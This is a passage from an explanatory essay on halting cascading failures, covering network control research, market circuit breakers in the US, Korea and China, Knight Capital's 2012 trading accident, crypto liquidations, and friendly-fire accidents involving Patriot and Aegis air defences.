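Engineers often assume that such systems behave linearly for small changes. Sun and Motter found a reason to doubt that this assumption works for control. Suppose a driver moving forward at 10 metres a second wants to be one metre further back at the same speed. If the car can gain or lose 5 metres a second each second, the driver has to brake for 10 metres, reverse for 21 and then accelerate forward for 10. Even a one-centimetre correction takes a trip of about 40 metres. Similarly, when a controller drives only some of the nodes in a linear network, most states have nearby targets that can be reached only by a long path.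 With 15 nodes out of 100 under control, the average path to a target 0.01 units away was about 100,000 units long, which takes the system outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, concludes that the controllability of a linear network is neither necessary nor sufficient for control of a nonlinear network with the same links. *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011) gives a two-node counterexample. Motter adds that real interventions usually work in only one direction (for example, it's easier to remove load from a network than to add capacity) and that a spreading cascade leaves almost no chance to observe the effect of one action before choosing the next.

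### Steering towards a state that recovers

Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2013), in *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics*, set a more achievable goal. A controller who can't put a system directly into the desired stable state may still be able to push it into that state's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system moves to that state on its own. AWS's engineers did something similar in October 2025, when they emptied the queues and left the management program to renew the leases itself.

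Nobody has a general way to map the basins of a large network, so the method searches for a way in:

1. Simulate what will happen without intervention, and find the moment when the system comes closest to the desired state.
2. Calculate which small change to the present state, among those the controller is allowed to make, would bring that closest point nearer.
3. Add the change, simulate again, and repeat until the system ends up in the desired state.

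The controller then applies the sum of these changes in one step. Sometimes the right change moves a node away from its desired value, so the solution is hard to guess.

They tested the method on a model of the New England power grid with 10 generators. In each simulation, a line short-circuited for 0.6 seconds and then disconnected. Of the 92 possible faults, 43 made the generators lose synchrony. The controller could change only the generators' frequencies, and the method found a successful intervention in 27 of the 43 cases. In the fault they describe in detail, the obvious remedy of resetting every generator to its desired frequency only delayed the failure. Such resets also failed in the 16 unsolved cases, so those cases may have had no solution.

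This is good evidence that actions the system would not take by itself could stop some cascades, but much weaker evidence that a control room could find those actions in time. The simulation starts from a known state and uses correct equations. In Ohio in 2003, the companies didn't agree on which lines were in service, so the first step of the method would have gone wrong. An operator also can't instantly change the speed of a heavy rotor. Cornelius and colleagues chose that intervention as an illustration, and they report that the method tolerates some noise and error in the model.

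*Networks in Motion* (2012) describes "a big leap between theoretical and practical applications" in this field. Albustami and Taha's recent method for finding the cheapest fast change in reactive power is closer to what a grid operator could use, but they too tested it on simulated grids.

### The experiment with two circuits

The strongest positive result comes from real but very simple hardware. In *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system* (2013), Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues built two nearly identical chaotic circuits, in which tiny differences grow quickly and the voltages never settle into a repeating pattern. The first circuit ran freely, while the second received a signal proportional to the difference between them, which kept the two in step most of the time.

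Occasionally the second circuit broke away briefly and then returned. In a record of nearly a million such events, the small and medium ones roughly followed a power law, but there were far more very large events, or dragon-kings, than the power law predicted. Sornette was one of the five researchers.

The team knew from earlier work that the largest events began near the point where all of a circuit's voltages and currents are zero. At that point the circuit is balanced but unstable, like a pencil standing on its tip. Close to it, the connection between the circuits is too weak to keep them synchronized, and by the paper's equations, the difference between them doubles about every 30 microseconds. The longer the circuits stay near the balance point, the larger the event.

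The researchers used the first circuit's distance from the balance point as a warning signal. This distance ranged up to about 4 in their units, and a large event was likely when it fell below 0.5 and stayed there. They chose 0.5 by trial to minimize false predictions.

Whenever the distance was below 0.5, an extra connection nudged the second circuit towards the first. The nudge was only 3% of the system's normal range and was active 1.5% of the time. The largest events disappeared, and the small and medium ones continued as before.

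Such a small correction was enough because it came early. If a difference doubles every 30 microseconds, a correction made 150 microseconds sooner can be 32 times smaller. The researchers also only had to keep the circuits in a state to which they usually returned anyway, rather than move them to a new one.

The experimenters had several advantages that an insider usually lacks:

- They had accurate equations for both circuits, whose components they had matched to within 1%. A trading firm doesn't know its competitors' rules.
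- They could measure the state of both circuits continuously.
- They could watch the system fail as often as they liked. An exchange has only a handful of large crashes to learn from.
- The largest events all began near one known point. Investigators still can't explain many of the individual disconnections in the Iberian blackout.
- Their control was already connected in the right place, worked within microseconds and did no harm when it acted unnecessarily.
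- The circuits didn't change their behaviour to exploit the controller or get around it.

Even with these advantages, the equations didn't give the right threshold. The researchers had to set it to 0.32 in their model to reproduce the effect of a 0.5 threshold on the hardware. They also doubt that one method will work for every system.

The operator of a cloud service probably comes closest to their position. Throttling based on queue length, which AWS planned after its outage, works like the control in the circuit experiment. Both do nothing until a measurement crosses a threshold, then act before the loop has time to grow.

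### When preventing small cascades makes large ones worse

The circuit experiment removed the largest events without adding any others. That isn't possible in a system where load builds up and only failures remove it. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza studied such a system, a sandpile on a network, in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (2013).

In the model, each node has three neighbours and can hold two grains of sand. A third grain makes it topple and send one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. In the main simulations, each moving grain had a 5% chance of disappearing. The controller can only influence whether each new grain lands on a full node, where it starts a cascade, or on one with room. It can't strengthen a node or stop a cascade.

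The controller can't change the average number of topples per new grain, which is 1/0.15, or 6.7. Each topple moves three grains and loses 0.15 grains on average, and in the long run one grain has to disappear for each one that arrives. If 99% of new grains start a cascade, the average cascade has 6.7 topples. If the controller avoids full nodes so well that only 5% of grains start one, the average cascade has 133. In the simulations, very large cascades became more common when the controller avoided cascades and rarer when it triggered them.

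Which policy is better depends on how damage grows with the size of a cascade. If damage is proportional to size, avoiding cascades leaves the total unchanged and gives more quiet days. Noël and colleagues assumed instead that large cascades do disproportionately more damage. In one version, each topple beyond the first 10,000 did about seven times as much damage as an earlier one. For many settings, an intermediate policy then did the least damage. It let some small cascades happen, or deliberately started them, as foresters burn undergrowth to prevent larger fires.

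The argument is sound for the sandpile, but real operators have more options. They can add capacity, reduce demand or loosen the coupling, all of which relieve the system without a failure. The OPA model's result about suppressing small blackouts has the same limitation. A deliberate small failure can also turn into a large one. The Twitter outage described earlier began with a test that engineers ran on a busy day. An operator who cut off a town to make a regional blackout less likely would be blamed immediately, and nobody could show that the cut had prevented one.

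### How long there is to intervene in a market

In a market, the load that builds up is often borrowed money. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) simulated 50 investment funds with overlapping holdings in 50 assets. Simulated trading programs set each asset's price through an order book.

Each fund has to keep its leverage, the value of its assets divided by its own money, at or below a limit. Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own and a limit of 3, and it holds $3 million of assets. If prices fall by 5%, it loses $150,000. It now has $850,000 of its own and $2.85 million of assets, a leverage of about 3.35. To get back to 3, it has to sell $300,000 of assets. The sale pushes down the price of those assets for every other fund that holds them, and some of those funds then have to sell too.

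The researchers started each simulation with a forced sale large enough to cause a flash crash in one asset, defined as a fall of 5% within five minutes, and then didn't intervene. As leverage rose, the market changed abruptly from hardly any funds failing to almost all of them failing. In the unstable range, flash crashes spread from asset to asset within minutes.

The most effective way to slow the spread was to let funds exceed their leverage limit slightly before they had to sell. In the example above, a fund that must sell once its leverage is 1% over the limit can absorb a price fall of only about 0.5%, while a fund that may go 3% over can absorb about 1.4%. When the simulated funds had more than 3% of tolerance, the speed of contagion dropped almost to zero in the case the researchers examined. However, if a crash happens anyway, each fund has more to sell.

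Other precautions worked only in some conditions. At a leverage of 1.5, spreading each fund's money over more assets made the market safer, and no wave of failures occurred once funds held at least three quarters of the assets. At a leverage of 3, this diversification gave a crash more routes between funds. Similar portfolios were dangerous at low leverage, as most earlier research would predict, but at high leverage, moderately or well diversified funds were sometimes safer when their portfolios overlapped more. A regulator who didn't know which of these conditions applied could easily make the market less safe, much as Spain's grid operators raised the voltage by damping the oscillations.

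Paulin and colleagues suggest that precautions may work better than reactions because there is so little time to react. They infer this from the speed of the simulated contagion, and did not compare different reactions in the runs that measured it. A few minutes is too short for regulators to work out what is happening and agree on a response. Programs can act much faster, so an automatic response designed and tested in advance could still work in time.

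## Automatic halts, limits and load shedding

The simplest response to prepare in advance is to stop. A household fuse melts when too much current flows through it, whatever the cause, so the electrician who installs it doesn't need to know when trouble will come. Stock exchanges apply the same idea in circuit breakers, rules that stop or slow trading when prices move beyond a set limit. A halt of this kind needs three things:

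- **A limit that someone can measure.** In the earlier example of two trading programs, the exchange suspends trading once the price is 10% below the morning's. It can do that without knowing either program's rule.
- **The authority to stop everyone.** If the same shares also trade on a second exchange that has no limit, programs A and B can carry on selling there.
- **A state in which stopping is safe.** Most shareholders can go without trading for fifteen minutes. An aircraft can't go without its engines for that long.

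### The American rules

American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The 15-minute halts apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen at most once a day. The exchanges adopted the first version of these rules in 1988, after the 1987 crash, and began the current version as a trial in 2012. The SEC approved it permanently in March 2022.

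A separate rule, limit up-limit down, bars trades in an individual share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is normally 5% either side for the largest companies and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Accenture traded at $39.98 shortly before it fell to one cent in May 2010. Under this rule, it could not at first have traded below about $38.

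Futures exchanges also use price limits. When a contract falls to its limit, people can still trade it, unlike in a halt, but not at a lower price. This stops the recorded price from falling further, though sellers may find no buyers at the limit.

### How they fared in 2015 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in China, the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell more than 5% before the market opened, and the E-mini future reached its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The index never fell 7%, the drop that triggers the market-wide circuit breaker. But there were 1,278 trading pauses in individual securities, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. About 85% of the day's pauses were in exchange-traded funds, according to an estimate reported in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC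 Scrutiny on ETFs*. Some of these funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned.

The pauses may have contributed to those discounts, because a pause that protects one security also makes related ones harder to price. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 and trades at $90. A market maker would normally buy the fund and sell the shares, which pushes the two prices together. But if a tenth of the shares are paused or haven't opened yet, the market maker can't sell them and doesn't know what they are worth. It is sensible for the market maker to wait, but meanwhile the fund's price can fall further and trigger a pause in the fund too.

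The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, for the first time since October 1997. The table is based on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Index reached −7% at | After trading resumed | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | recovered to −5.5%, then fell again | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | recovered a little, then fell again | −9.5% |
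| 16 March | 9:30:01 | reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group's members came from the exchanges and their regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the people judging the breaker were those who ran and used it. The conclusion is also hard to test, because markets often become calmer after their wildest few minutes anyway, and there was no American market without a breaker to compare with. Prices kept falling after three of the halts, but this isn't evidence that the breaker failed, because investors had good reasons to think that companies were worth less.

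The halts exposed a coordination problem between the futures and stock markets. Before three of them, E-mini futures had already fallen to their 5% overnight limit, so their price could no longer show how far shares were likely to fall at the opening. The futures exchange later widened the overnight limit to 7% and arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a halt, so that share traders would have a fresh price to work from. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, criticizes the continuing lack of a coordinated halt in American markets outside regular hours.

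That month, trading also paused at least once in the shares of more than 28% of the companies listed on the two main American exchanges, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

### Korea's record year

The American breaker has hardly been needed since. The S&P 500 lost nearly 6% on 4 April 2025, and its largest one-day fall after that was 4.36%, on 5 November 2026, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026). Both closing losses were below the 7% trigger.

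South Korea has used its circuit breaker far more often. The Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the Kospi, has been down at least 8% for one minute, and it has further thresholds at 15% and 20%. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counts the halt of 7 July 2026 as the sixth that year and the twelfth in the exchange's history, so half of all its halts by then had come in 2026. By 6 November the year's total had reached eleven, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026), or ten, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

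Halts had different results on different days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* reports that on 28 July trading stopped soon after 10 a.m. with the index just over 8% down, and that the index closed 10.84% down. On 15 October it closed 7.57% down, slightly above the level that had triggered the halt. During a halt in Seoul, investors in New York can still trade funds that own Korean shares. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) warns that the prices of these funds may then drift from the value of their holdings.

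Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar. When index futures have moved by 5%, it suspends trading programs' orders in one direction for five minutes, while other orders continue. The United States abandoned its own version in 1999. Korea's had operated 72 times across the country's two share markets by 30 July, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026). Critics say that orders pile up during the five minutes and then arrive together. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, thinks they are blaming the mechanism for a correction that had to come after an overheated market. The number of activations is not enough to decide who is right, because even a sidecar that worked perfectly would operate often in a volatile year.

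A limit on price moves can also be a poor guide to where the danger is. In September the exchange opened an evening session for about 2,700 shares. Its two-minute pauses for individual shares were triggered 1,637 times in the first four hours, about four times as often as in the regular session that day, although prices were less volatile overall than during the day. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* attributes the pauses to thin order books.

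### China in 2016 and the magnet effect

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. On 4 January 2016, the first day of the rule, the index fell by 5% shortly after 1 p.m. Trading resumed after the pause, and within minutes the fall reached 7% and the markets closed. On 7 January both halts came within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a later study in the *Investment Analysts Journal*, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

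One explanation is the magnet effect, in which people trade sooner because a halt is near, and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect by comparing the same market with and without a breaker. Investors in the model disagree about the future, and the more optimistic ones borrow to hold more shares.

Suppose an investor has $100 and borrows $200 to buy $300 of shares. While the market is open, the investor can keep the debt manageable by selling a few shares after each fall. But if trading halts and resumes 40% lower, the shares lose $120, which is more than the investor's original $100. An investor who expects a halt therefore wants to sell perhaps half the shares beforehand, so that the same fall would cost only $60. More cautious investors have to buy those shares, and they will do so only at a lower price. The circuit breaker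 itself thus causes selling that pushes the price towards the limit at which trading halts.

The model predicts that volatility rises sharply near the limit, which makes the index more likely to reach it. If the index moves randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it touches the limit during the next hour is twice the chance that it ends the hour below the limit. When the index is one percentage point above the limit and its typical hourly movement (the standard deviation) is one point, it has a 32% chance of touching the limit within the hour. If the typical movement is two points, the chance is 62%. Chen, Petukhov and Wang reported in a 2017 draft that the presence of the breaker makes the market more likely to reach the triggering price.

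The same calculation suggests that China's thresholds were a bad choice even without a magnet effect. After the first halt, the index had to fall only two more points to close the market. If it typically moves two points in the time remaining, it would do so about 32% of the time. The American levels of 7% and 13% are six points apart, and the same index would fall that far about 0.3% of the time. The second figure is certainly higher in reality, because large falls are more common than this random movement implies, but the difference is still very large. Two early closes in four days therefore don't show how strong the magnet effect was.

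The direct evidence conflicts. Chen and his co-authors report that market data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse, and found by one measure that those limits attracted prices six times as strongly once the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, examined the American halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards.

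That result counts against a strong effect, but March 2020 was a poor test. On three of the four days, the index reached the limit within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March it took one second. Any rush to sell before the halt could have happened overnight in the futures market, where it would be hard to distinguish from a reaction to bad news. The index approached the limit gradually only on 18 March, when prices fell for about two hours before the halt. A better test would compare many days when the index came close to a limit with equally bad days in a similar market whose limit was further away.

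*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests tying halts to volatility instead of a price level, which would give traders no fixed price to race towards. Chen's group says, in the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), that a circuit breaker can make investors worse off if they trade mainly to share risks, but better off if irrational speculation matters more.

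Regulators may also be tempted to change a limit during a crisis. On 19 October 2026, in the middle of a sell-off, Indonesia's exchange cut the maximum daily fall for most shares from 15% to 7%, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *IDX Acts Swiftly To Support Market Stability* (2026). If investors think a share is worth 30% less than its current price, it can fall to that level in three days under the old limit and five under the new one. The tighter limit gives owners more time to think but also leaves them unable to sell for longer.

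### Knight Capital and halts inside a firm

A trading firm can halt its own trading without waiting for the exchange to act. It can check each order against a pre-trade limit before sending it, and use a kill switch to cancel a program's orders and prevent the program from sending more. Knight Capital, a large American broker, needed both safeguards on 1 August 2012.

Knight had updated its order router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The router sends customers' orders to the market in smaller pieces. Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician did not copy the new code to one of the servers and nobody checked. Old code on that server had once counted the pieces and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight had since moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and never retested the old code.

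When the market opened, that server began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC. That is almost 1,500 trades a second. The staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the old code run there too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, according to Courthouse News, which quotes the SEC's order.

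This was mainly a component failure, but it shows how little a firm needs to know to halt a program. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. A $50 million limit on the total would have stopped the router in about twenty seconds, without anyone having to find the bad server first. An even simpler check would have compared the shares traded with the shares customers had ordered.

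Knight also had a warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, Advisor.ca reports. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that the firm had failed to review them properly. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the market. Mondaq explains that the rule requires controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that firms also need controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

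A kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm with the positions it already has, so it is mainly useful if triggered early. It can also hurt other traders, as it did on 6 May 2010, when many market makers stopped their programs at the same time.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

No exchange or regulator has the authority to halt all cryptocurrency trading. Much of this trading uses perpetual futures, which are contracts on the price of a coin that never expire. A trader with $1,000 can hold $10,000 of these contracts, but then loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10%. At about that point, the exchange's software automatically closes the position by selling the contracts, which is called a liquidation. The sale pushes the price down further. A trader who holds eight times their own money loses it all after a 12.5% fall, and one who holds five times loses it all after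 a 20% fall. Liquidating one group can therefore push the price low enough to liquidate the next.

On 10 October 2025 the United States announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in 24 hours, according to a consultancy cited in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) reports that prices showed no critical slowing down beforehand. A circuit breaker wouldn't have needed that warning signal, because it acts on the fall itself.

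The exchanges had a last resort called auto-deleveraging instead of a halt. If the trader with $1,000 loses $1,500 before the software can sell the position, $500 is missing. Once any reserve fund runs out, the exchange closes the positions of traders who had bet on a fall, at a price that reduces their profit by $500. On Hyperliquid, one of the larger exchanges, these closures totaled about $2.05 billion that day. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes an episode concentrated in five minutes and identifies three waves of $177 million, $93 million and $387 million. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that Binance and other major exchanges also used the procedure.

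This keeps an exchange solvent but can cause more selling elsewhere. Many traders who bet on a coin's fall on an exchange also own the coin somewhere else, so that gains on one position cover losses on the other. When the exchange closes the profitable bet, the trader is left with coins that are losing value and may sell them.

Pausing trading would have been much safer if every exchange had done it together. An exchange that pauses alone leaves its customers unable to react while prices keep moving elsewhere, and some of them will owe more than they have by the time it reopens. A conventional futures broker can demand the money afterwards from a customer it knows. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* points out that recovering the debt later often isn't feasible in crypto markets, so the exchange has to restore its solvency immediately, by applying a rule.

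Nobody knows how much of the fall a common halt would have prevented, because some of it was a response to real news and researchers don't have complete records of the forced sales. Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) inferred their effects from other trading data.

### Load shedding and throttling

Electricity supply and demand have to match continuously, so a power grid can't pause for fifteen minutes as a stock market can. When supply falls short, operators cut off some customers to keep the rest connected.

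Load shedding also solves the problem of authority, because thousands of relays owned by different companies can respond to the grid's frequency without communicating. The American share market has to calculate its common measurement, an index, and the working group on the March 2020 halts recommended a second, independent calculation in case the first failed.

Cloud services can throttle requests, which in the earlier retry storm meant rejecting about one new request in six. Unlike a home disconnected from the grid, a program whose request has failed often tries again a few seconds later. Throttling therefore works only if the rejected programs wait, or if rejecting a request takes much less work than answering it.

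| Response | What it sacrifices | How the failure can move |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | everyone's ability to trade for a time | people sell in markets that are still open, or all at once on reopening |
| Kill switch | one firm's trading | the firm is stuck with its positions, and other traders lose a buyer |
| Auto-deleveraging | some traders' profits and protection | those traders sell what they own elsewhere |
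| Load shedding | some customers' power | voltage rises where those customers had been holding it down |
| Throttling | some requests | rejected programs try again, or work piles up in another service |

Halts, limits and load shedding each act on a particular quantity, and they can fail when the feedback loop sustaining the failure runs through a different one. This is why load shedding in Spain couldn't correct the excessive voltage, and why the five-second trading pause of 2010 steadied futures but not individual shares.

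Restarting a halted system needs as much preparation as stopping it. Exchanges usually reopen with an auction, which collects orders for a few minutes and finds the price at which the most shares can change hands. If sellers still outnumber buyers, the imbalance is visible before anyone trades, and new buyers have time to respond. AWS had to improvise its restart procedure during the outage of October 2025.

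## Accidents with automated air defences

An air defence battery cannot safely stop in the way a stock exchange usually can, because a missile may then reach the people the battery protects. Its commanders also have very little time to decide. For both reasons, air defences were among the first weapons to fire automatically, and they have the longest record of accidents.

An automated weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without a further human decision, whether or not a human supervises it. The Patriot, a ground-based missile system the US Army first fielded in 1984, becomes an automated weapon when its crew switches it to automatic mode.

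### Approving a shot and vetoing one

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object. Software then classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile, based on its flight path and whether it answers a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should recognise. The crew also consider other information, such as which aircraft are due to return. The battery then fires or holds its fire, and the crew can abort a missile in flight.

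In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The difference matters most when the operator is confused or distracted. Doing nothing in semi-automatic mode spares a friendly aircraft but also lets an enemy missile through, whereas doing nothing in automatic mode lets the battery fire on either.

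Which mode is better depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. If Iraq had fired 400 missiles while 1,000 friendly aircraft were flying, the same software would probably have reported no false ones.

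Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built for use at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where air traffic is heavier and harder to identify, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because people can't handle each step of such an interception fast enough. Hawley writes that the mode's apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it then cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews.

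### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors, including these:

- The software was looking for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them.
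- The Tornado's transponder, the device that answers the coded query, did not reply. Its power supply had probably failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have that code loaded. (If the whole transponder had lost power, the second code might not have helped.)
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about the other aircraft in the area.
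- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but on generic threats instead of false alarms. It also found that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

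US Central Command gave a shorter explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and finding that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful for prevention, because some other transponder was bound to fail over tens of thousands of flights. By that account the crew launched the missile themselves, so automation mattered mainly in classifying the aircraft.

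### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes what happened next, in early April:

- Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars could create these "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.
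- The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare for a possible engagement.
- The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
- The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position of the missile. There was no missile, but there was a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it.

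The pilot, Nathan White, was killed. The standby order was a sensible local halt, but it meant that making a launcher ready, normally a routine step, had the effect of an order to fire. Nobody had redesigned the restart procedure to suit the new way of stopping.

Blame for the shooting is disputed. According to a 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database, the military took more than twenty months to release its investigation, which traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

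The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. It was partly luck that the restriction did no harm, because no more missiles came.

### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, counting eight of the nine interceptions as successful and the ninth as probably successful. But two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* puts the proportion at three in twelve because it includes an incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

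The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it already had in training exercises. Patriot, the Navy's ships and the airborne radar planes shared much less information than people assumed. The mostly automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board wanted more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

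Hawley agrees about the automatic mode but doubts that rules requiring more human control achieve much. Operators are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, whatever the rules require. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know when to distrust the software. He isn't against automation, and thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

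The Army changed its training after 2003 to include incidents like these. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He bases his case largely on long experience and general research on automation. A more direct test would be to replay the two 2003 tracks in a simulator and compare how many crews hold their fire after the old training and after the training he recommends.

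### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies aircraft and can automate much of the firing sequence. But the crew made the decision to fire, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

The official investigation found that Aegis had given them accurate data. The airliner was climbing, as an ordinary passenger flight would. The crew reported that it was descending towards them, and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. *Machine Failing* reviews several explanations for the difference:

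- The Navy and Congress emphasised stress and expectation. A crew prepared for an Iranian attack may have overlooked whatever didn't fit.
- Aegis may have changed the airliner's label. The ship first tracked it as number 4474, while another American ship had entered it as 4131. Aegis apparently settled on 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft.
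- An operator may have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as a falling altitude. The display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.

Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved the airliner, because people approved the decision to fire. The Patriot crews trusted incorrect output from their system, while the crew of the *Vincennes* acted on a false report even though their system had the correct data. In each case the crew needed a quick way to check one important fact. For the *Vincennes*, an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough.

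### Three explanations

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to automated weapons. It argues that accidents are inevitable because the weapons are likely to be complex and tightly coupled. It also argues that human supervisors are unlikely to solve the problem, because they are one more backup. Backups add complexity, as Perrow pointed out, and the paper adds that they encourage people to take more risks.

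UNIDIR also points out that safety competes with other military aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, and may not want it to be predictable if that helps the enemy. Software that learns from data makes safety harder to ensure, because nobody can fully inspect what it has learned or prove how it will behave. Google had driven its experimental cars more than two million kilometres by 2016 and still thought they needed much more testing. It is hard to imagine testing a weapon that thoroughly in realistic conditions.

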